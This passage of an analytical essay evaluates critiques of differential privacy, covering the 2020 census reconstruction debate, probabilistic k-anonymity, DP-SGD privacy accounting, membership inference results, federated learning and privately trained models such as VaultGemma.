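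Kenny and colleagues measured the effect on voting districts in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, published in *Science Advances* in 2021. Using the Bureau's test data with an epsilon of 12.2, they found that the Bureau's method systematically undercounted racially and politically mixed precincts. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues cite an earlier forecast by Santos-Lozada and others, who used 2019 test data with an epsilon of 6. They found large changes in the counts of minorities in small and rural areas, enough to alter estimates of differences in death rates. The Bureau raised epsilon to more than three times that value before the final release, so neither study measures the errors in the published data. But the increase supports the main point of "The Limits of Differential Privacy", because the Bureau had to give up much of its formal guarantee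 when users complained about accuracy.

### Was there a threat to begin with?

The Bureau adopted differential privacy because of an experiment on its own 2010 census. Its researchers used the published tables to reconstruct a record for every person in the country, with block, age, sex, race and ethnicity. About 46% of the reconstructed records matched a real one exactly. The researchers then linked the records to names in commercial databases. They proposed names for 45% of the population and got 38% of those right, which is 17% of the population, or 52 million people. The Bureau had already protected the 2010 tables with a traditional method, swapping some households' records between places.

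Francis considered the attack "by no means a home run", because each identification was more likely to be wrong than right. Anyone without the confidential census records also couldn't tell which ones were right. The Bureau later estimated that an attacker with a list of names, addresses and ages as accurate as the census could correctly identify 179 million people, and would be right about three times in four. That attacker would already know most of what the records contain, and would mainly learn people's race and ethnicity.

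In *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, published in the *Journal of Official Statistics* in 2023, Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer argue that accurate statistics do not automatically expose a database, and that traditional methods can prevent reconstruction if an agency uses them properly. They think the size of the areas for which an agency publishes exact counts matters even more than the method it uses. They also object to treating a good reconstruction as evidence of reidentification, since a reconstructed record has no name attached.

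Simson Garfinkel, who had worked on the Bureau's system, replied in the same journal that older methods were not an option for 2020 and differential privacy was the only realistic choice. He conceded that it has a social drawback, because it forces agencies to admit that accurate statistics reduce privacy. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer disagreed, calling the older methods "still a viable option" in the title of their rejoinder.

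Critics are right that the 46% figure is weak evidence of harm. On a block where everyone is white, anybody can guess a resident's race, and differential privacy would not prevent that either. But the Bureau separately measured a reidentification rate of 17% on data that already had traditional protection, which is hard to dismiss. How serious that is depends partly on the law. The 2021 article cites Steven Ruggles and others, who argue that the law requires the Bureau to prevent people from being identified but not to mask their characteristics. On that reading, an attack that is usually wrong and reveals only race and ethnicity may not justify less accurate statistics for the whole country. The experiment shows that swapping as the Bureau practised it in 2010 was not enough against a well-informed attacker, but it leaves open whether a stronger version would have worked, and whether it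 would have damaged the data less than differential privacy.

### The alternative that the authors propose

In their 2025 paper, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue for a revised form of k-anonymity. The original condition concerns only what the data look like, and some ways of meeting it can be partly reversed. For example, if a program replaces "France" with a broader category only where strictly necessary, an attacker who knows the rule can sometimes work out the original value. The revised form, *probabilistic k-anonymity*, instead requires that even an attacker who knows the method and has an outside list of names have at most a 1/k chance of linking a person on the list to the right record.

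One way to do this is to sort similar people into groups of at least k and shuffle their identifying attributes within each group. If three patients aged 31, 34 and 36 form a group, someone looking for the 34-year-old after the shuffle has a one-in-three chance of finding the right medical record, while the average age and the full list of ages stay the same. An agency also needs to alter only the records at risk, whereas differential privacy applies the same noise to common and unusual records.

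If all three patients have the same disease, the attacker doesn't need to find the right record. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez would therefore also require each group to contain varied confidential values, but they acknowledge that this can backfire. If 1% of patients have a disease, a group in which half have it satisfies the rule very well, yet it raises the attacker's estimate of the chance that a given member has the disease from 1% to 50%. The agency must still decide which attributes an attacker might know. It can avoid guessing by treating every attribute as identifying, but then it loses much of the advantage in accuracy.

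The paper also holds differential privacy to a stricter standard than k-anonymity. It counts even a small positive epsilon as a weakness, because only an epsilon of zero hides a person perfectly, and concludes that agencies must test the protection afterwards. Yet it calls k-anonymity meaningful for any k above 1, even though a k of 2 allows an attacker to be right half the time. An epsilon of 0.1 hardly changes any risk, so it is a useful guarantee even without a test. It is much more reasonable to require testing for epsilons as large as those used for the census.

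A more basic problem with k-anonymity, which Cyffers also raises, is that it can fail when releases overlap. Suppose two hospitals each publish a file in which a patient belongs to a group of five. If the patient is the only person in both groups, anyone who compares the files can pick out the record. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez admit this, and also that "no other privacy model in the literature performs better than DP" when releases overlap. They do not claim that the probabilistic version solves the problem. This is a serious limitation for a census, which publishes many overlapping tables about the same people.

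Their other proposal, *individual differential privacy*, keeps the e^ε limit but applies it only to comparisons between the real dataset and datasets that differ from it in one record. Ordinary differential privacy applies the limit to every possible pair of datasets that differ in one record. Consider the median of 10,000 incomes between 0 and 100,000. If half the incomes were 0 and half were 100,000, changing one could move the median by 50,000, so the ordinary definition requires noise of scale 50,000 at epsilon 1. In a real population, with many incomes near the middle, one change might move the median by only 10, and individual differential privacy would allow noise of scale 10. However, the guarantee no longer extends to groups of people. Researchers also need to know the amount of noise to correct for it, but that amount depends on the confidential data, so publishing it may reveal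 something about those data.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez support their case with a review they wrote with Vasto-Terrientes for *IEEE Security & Privacy*, which covers ten years of deployments. They report that most projects used very large epsilons without testing the protection that remained, and that repeated releases often pushed the total epsilon into two or three digits even when each release had an epsilon of 1 or less. They conclude that only interactive systems, which answer queries one at a time, have combined useful results with meaningful privacy.

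Desfontaines's list supports the first two findings better than the third. Its only interactive system is LinkedIn's, which lets marketers query data about the people who engage with their content. Each query has an epsilon of 0.15, but one analyst's monthly allowance is 34.9. Some of the lowest epsilons are for ordinary published statistics. Microsoft's figures on US broadband coverage have an epsilon of 0.2 covering all of a user's data, and Wikipedia's daily page views by country have had an epsilon of 0.72 per user per day since February 2023.

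## Training machine learning models

A trained neural network can reveal some of its training data. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, and an attacker can often use membership inference to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Differential privacy limits both kinds of leak. *The Limits of Differential Privacy* argues that this protection is mostly nominal in practice, because researchers use large epsilons and a relaxed definition, and that their models still lose a lot of accuracy. The article's main example is *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which established the usual form of DP-SGD, now the standard method of private training.

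### How DP-SGD works

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. For each training example, the program calculates a gradient, a list showing how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. DP-SGD changes this procedure as follows:

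1. It picks each example for the batch at random, with a small probability q.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example.
3. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a fixed length C to exactly that length.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σC to every entry, and divides by the expected batch size.
5. It moves the weights according to the result and records the privacy loss.

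Clipping limits the sensitivity, because no example, however unusual, can shift the sum by more than C. The noise in the sum doesn't depend on the batch size, so it is 40 times smaller in an average over 4,000 examples than in an average over 100. Choosing the batch at random also helps, because an example that isn't in the batch loses no privacy at that step. The final guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the training method and has all the model's weights.

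### Where the epsilon of 20 came from

Training passes through the data many times, and every pass, or epoch, adds to the privacy loss. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues write that epsilon reaches 20 after 350 epochs, and that Abadi and colleagues avoided this by switching to the relaxed definition with a delta. This misreads the paper, which compares two ways of calculating epsilon for the same training run, with the same noise and the same delta of 0.00001:

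| Epochs | Epsilon, older method | Epsilon, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.34 | 1.26 |
| 400 | 24.22 | 2.55 |

The article's figure of 20 seems to come from the older method's curve. Both columns include the same delta, so adding a delta can't explain the difference.

The improvement came from tighter accounting. With batches of 1% of the data, 400 epochs take 40,000 steps. Adding up the worst-case privacy losses would give an epsilon of several hundred, but the total loss would only get that high if the noise favored the attacker at nearly every step. The loss varies randomly from step to step and is sometimes negative. The new method, the "moments accountant", calculates the average of e^(λ × loss) at each step for a range of values of λ. The logarithms of these averages add up over the steps, and the program converts the totals into the smallest epsilon they allow for the chosen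 delta. Epsilon then grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many epochs only doubled it.

A year later, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, including all three of the article's authors, correctly called the moments accountant a major breakthrough in reducing epsilon. The article is right, though, that the guarantee is relaxed. Noise drawn from a bell curve can't satisfy the original definition at any epsilon, because the ratio between two bell curves with different centers grows without limit far from those centers.

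The article's accuracy figures appear in the paper by Abadi and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures in ten classes, their private networks got 73% right at epsilon 8 and 67% at epsilon 2, while the same type of network reached about 86% without protection. But the private networks reused layers trained on a similar public dataset and retrained only the last few. That approach reaches about 80% without noise, so privacy reduced accuracy by about 7 points at epsilon 8 rather than 13. The article also leaves out the paper's easier test, recognizing handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Accuracy there was 98.3% without protection, 97% at epsilon 8, 95% at epsilon 2, and 90% at epsilon 0.5, which is well within the article's limit of 1.

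### Is delta too large?

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a delta of 0.00001 is half of 1/n, where n is the number of records. Citing Dwork and Roth's textbook, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues object that a delta of this order is dangerous, and they are right about its size. *Randomized Response Surveys*, a guide from the open-source software project OpenDP, recommends a delta of at most 1/n², which for 50,000 records is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 25,000 times smaller.

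Suppose a program tosses a coin and, on heads, publishes one of 50,000 records in full, chosen at random. Each record has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being published, so the program satisfies the relaxed definition with a delta of 0.00001 and an epsilon of 0, even though it exposes someone's full record half the time.

Canonne (2021) gives a similar example in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, but explains that algorithms used in practice don't fail like this. When the privacy loss from bell-curve noise exceeds epsilon, it usually does so only slightly, and the risk of a larger loss falls quickly. Under the formula that converts the Census Bureau's rho into epsilon, a single noisy release with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ also has an epsilon of 10.9 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. For the coin-tossing program, by contrast, no epsilon, however large, brings delta below 10⁻⁵.

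The objection is therefore sound as a warning about the definition, but it does not show that DP-SGD puts whole records at risk. A smaller delta would also have little downside, and Blanco-Justicia and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ in their own experiments. Even so, the habit of setting delta near 1/n has lasted. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) set delta to the largest power of ten that is no more than 1/n, while noting that much smaller values often hardly change epsilon.

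### Do simpler methods protect as well?

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues compared DP-SGD with two standard remedies for overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples much better than new ones. Dropout randomly disconnects parts of the network during training, and L2 regularization penalizes large weights. To measure privacy, they ran membership inference attacks and calculated the attacker's advantage, the share of training records that the attack correctly flags minus the share of other records that it wrongly flags. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, delta was 10⁻⁶ and the privacy unit was one picture:

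| Training method | Accuracy | Attacker's advantage | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67.4% | 0.642 | 88 |
| Dropout and L2 | 71.8% | 0.099 | 97 |
| DP-SGD, epsilon 1 | 37.8% | 0.10 | 3,830 |
| DP-SGD, epsilon 8 | 44.0% | 0.09 | 3,819 |
| DP-SGD, epsilon 483 | 49.9% | 0.10 | 4,255 |

By these figures, DP-SGD took about 40 times as long as dropout with L2, was far less accurate, and resisted the attacks no better, but the DP-SGD networks were badly tuned. They used batches of 100 pictures, although Abadi and colleagues had already found that even 600 gave poor results on CIFAR-10 and had used 2,000 or 4,000. The 2022 paper's own survey lists a network by Papernot and others that reached 66.2% accuracy at an epsilon of 7.53.

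DP-SGD also did better in the paper's other experiments. When the network reused layers trained on public photographs, it reached 79.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at epsilon 1, compared with 85.2% without protection and 84.3% with dropout and L2 regularization. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues call the losses at such epsilons unacceptable, which seems too strong for a loss of six points.

The attacks were also too crude to show how much protection a small epsilon adds. They did about equally well on CIFAR-10 at epsilons of 0.1 and 483. On MNIST, they scored an advantage of 0.201 at an epsilon of 0.112, although no attack can have a true advantage above about 0.06 at that epsilon. This is probably because the researchers reported the best score across many attacks and subsets of the data, which can make chance variation look like a leak.

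#### What epsilon guarantees against attacks

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues use a 2018 result by Yeom and others, that the attacker's advantage is at most e^ε − 1, to show that large epsilons offer no real guarantee. An advantage can never exceed 1, so this limit is useless once epsilon is above about 0.69, where e^ε − 1 passes 1.

A tighter limit follows from the link between differential privacy and hypothesis testing that Cyffers describes. With a delta of 0, an attack's rate of missed records plus e^ε times its rate of false alarms must be at least 1. The same holds with the two rates swapped. Adding the two inequalities gives

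attacker's advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

| Epsilon | Looser limit | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 2,980 | 0.9993 |

An epsilon of 1 or 2 guarantees some protection against the best possible attack. At 8 it guarantees almost none, as the critics say, and any protection depends on real attacks being weaker than the best possible one.

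#### The most exposed records

Average scores can also hide the complete exposure of a few people. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured the risk to each picture separately, using 20,000 networks that were each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's training pictures. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, their attack identified 4% of training pictures on average, but the most exposed one 99.9% of the time. The most exposed pictures were often mislabeled or odd, such as people labeled "truck" or a boat on land. In medical data, the equivalent might be a patient with a rare combination of symptoms. Differential privacy protects such patients too. At an epsilon of 2, an attack with a false alarm rate of 0.1% can identify any record at most about 0.74% of the time, plus a tiny addition for delta.

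Aerni and colleagues also tested five defenses that offer no formal guarantee, but dropout with L2 was not among them. They inserted pictures into the training data, chosen to be as vulnerable as the worst real ones, and adapted their attacks to each defense. The attacks' success rates were between 2 and more than 50 times higher than those for average pictures. A well-tuned version of DP-SGD, at 88% accuracy, leaked a tenth as much as the best of the five, which was slightly less accurate.

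However, that version had an epsilon above 3,000, and a more accurate one, at 91%, had an epsilon above 100 million. Both values are too large to guarantee any privacy. The result supports Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' view that DP-SGD with a huge epsilon is just added noise, and that researchers have to test how well it protects people. But it weakens their case for simpler methods, because a low average score for dropout and L2 regularization can't show that the most unusual people are safe.

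### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a model without gathering the data in one place. A server sends the current model to many clients, such as phones. Each client calculates an update from its own data and sends it back. The server then combines the updates and starts another round. The updates can still leak personal data, so researchers add noise to them.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues object that privacy loss grows with every round of training, so useful models need epsilons too large to be meaningful, "such as 50–100". They take this range from a 2020 paper by Wei and others. Smaller epsilons were possible, however. The federated learning results that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues surveyed in 2022, some of them from 2018 and 2019, all have epsilons of 3 or 8, which are far below 50 but still above the critics' limit of 1.

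Their second objection concerns the privacy unit. If a phone holds a thousand of its owner's heart-rate readings, a guarantee that hides one reading protects the owner very little. This is correct, but by 2018 Geyer and others, and McMahan and others, had already published methods that hide a client's entire contribution. The server limits the influence of each client's whole update and adds noise when it combines the updates. Triastcyn and Faltings, whom the article cites on federated learning, also reported client-level results in 2019. The article does not mention any of this, but the 2022 paper does.

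Client-level protection requires users to trust the server with their exact updates, and it can be costly when there are few clients. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues give these results for MNIST at epsilon 8, with the digits unevenly distributed among clients:

| Clients | Delta | Accuracy without protection | Accuracy with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻³ | 97% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 96% |

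The more clients there are, the less relative noise it takes to hide one of them, just as with one income in a mean. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues think that only large companies can count on 10,000 clients, and that medical projects usually have far fewer. But in many medical projects the clients are hospitals, each with records from many patients, so it makes more sense to hide one patient's records than the whole hospital.

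### What private training achieves now

Accuracy has improved a great deal since 2016, when Abadi and colleagues got 73% on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8, mainly because researchers now train first on public data and use private data only for the final stage. Mokhtari and colleagues first trained on the public ImageNet photographs and report 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, with one picture as the privacy unit.

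But CIFAR-10 is now too easy to be very informative, because its everyday objects resemble those in public photographs. Medical images are a harder test. The next table gives Mokhtari and colleagues' results for judging the severity of diabetic eye disease from retinal images, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%. Delta is 10⁻⁵ and the privacy unit is again one image.

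| Public training data | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

In the second row, privacy lowers the score by only three points at epsilon 8, but by 14 at epsilon 1. The best system without privacy scores 95.1%, so the full gap is larger than in either row. On chest X-rays, a network trained without public data scored 78.2% at epsilon 1 and 79.7% at epsilon 8, with a delta of 10⁻⁶. The dataset has 224,316 pictures of 64,540 patients, about 3.5 each. An epsilon of 1 per picture therefore means 3 or 4 for a typical patient, the same weakness Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues found in federated learning.

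Public data make an even larger difference on ImageNet itself, which has many more classes than CIFAR-10. Cyffers puts the best fully private result at 39.2% accuracy with an epsilon of 8, compared with about 90% without privacy. Google DeepMind (2022) reached 86.7% at the same epsilon by starting from a model trained on a different dataset. Cyffers objects that the "public" and "private" sets in such experiments often overlap, so the results may show little about learning from data that are really private. The privacy guarantee also doesn't cover anyone whose pictures are in the public set.

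*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at epsilon 1 and 88.2% at epsilon 4, with a delta of 10⁻⁵ and without using public images. Its method protects each image but treats the label, which in a medical dataset could be the diagnosis, as public. These figures therefore aren't comparable with those for DP-SGD, which protects both.

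#### Language models

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with one billion parameters, trained with DP-SGD from the start. When the model came out in September 2025, it was the largest openly available one trained this way. Its epsilon is at most 2 and its delta at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

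The next table compares it with Gemma 3, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The first three rows come from Sinha and colleagues. The last comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measured the factual accuracy of the models' writing about science.

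| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Factual accuracy on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training is about five years behind nonprivate training. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 arises because VaultGemma used the data and methods of the older Gemma 2. To test for memorization, the researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued them with the original text. They found no exact or approximate memorization, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized some passages.

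VaultGemma meets neither of the article's conditions for a safe guarantee. Its epsilon is slightly above 1, and its delta, though very small, is slightly more than one divided by the number of training sequences (roughly 12.7 billion, containing 13 trillion tokens). The privacy unit is a bigger limitation. The training program could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate, so the epsilon for a passage in all seven copies could be as high as 14. Someone whose personal details appear in many different documents has even weaker protection.
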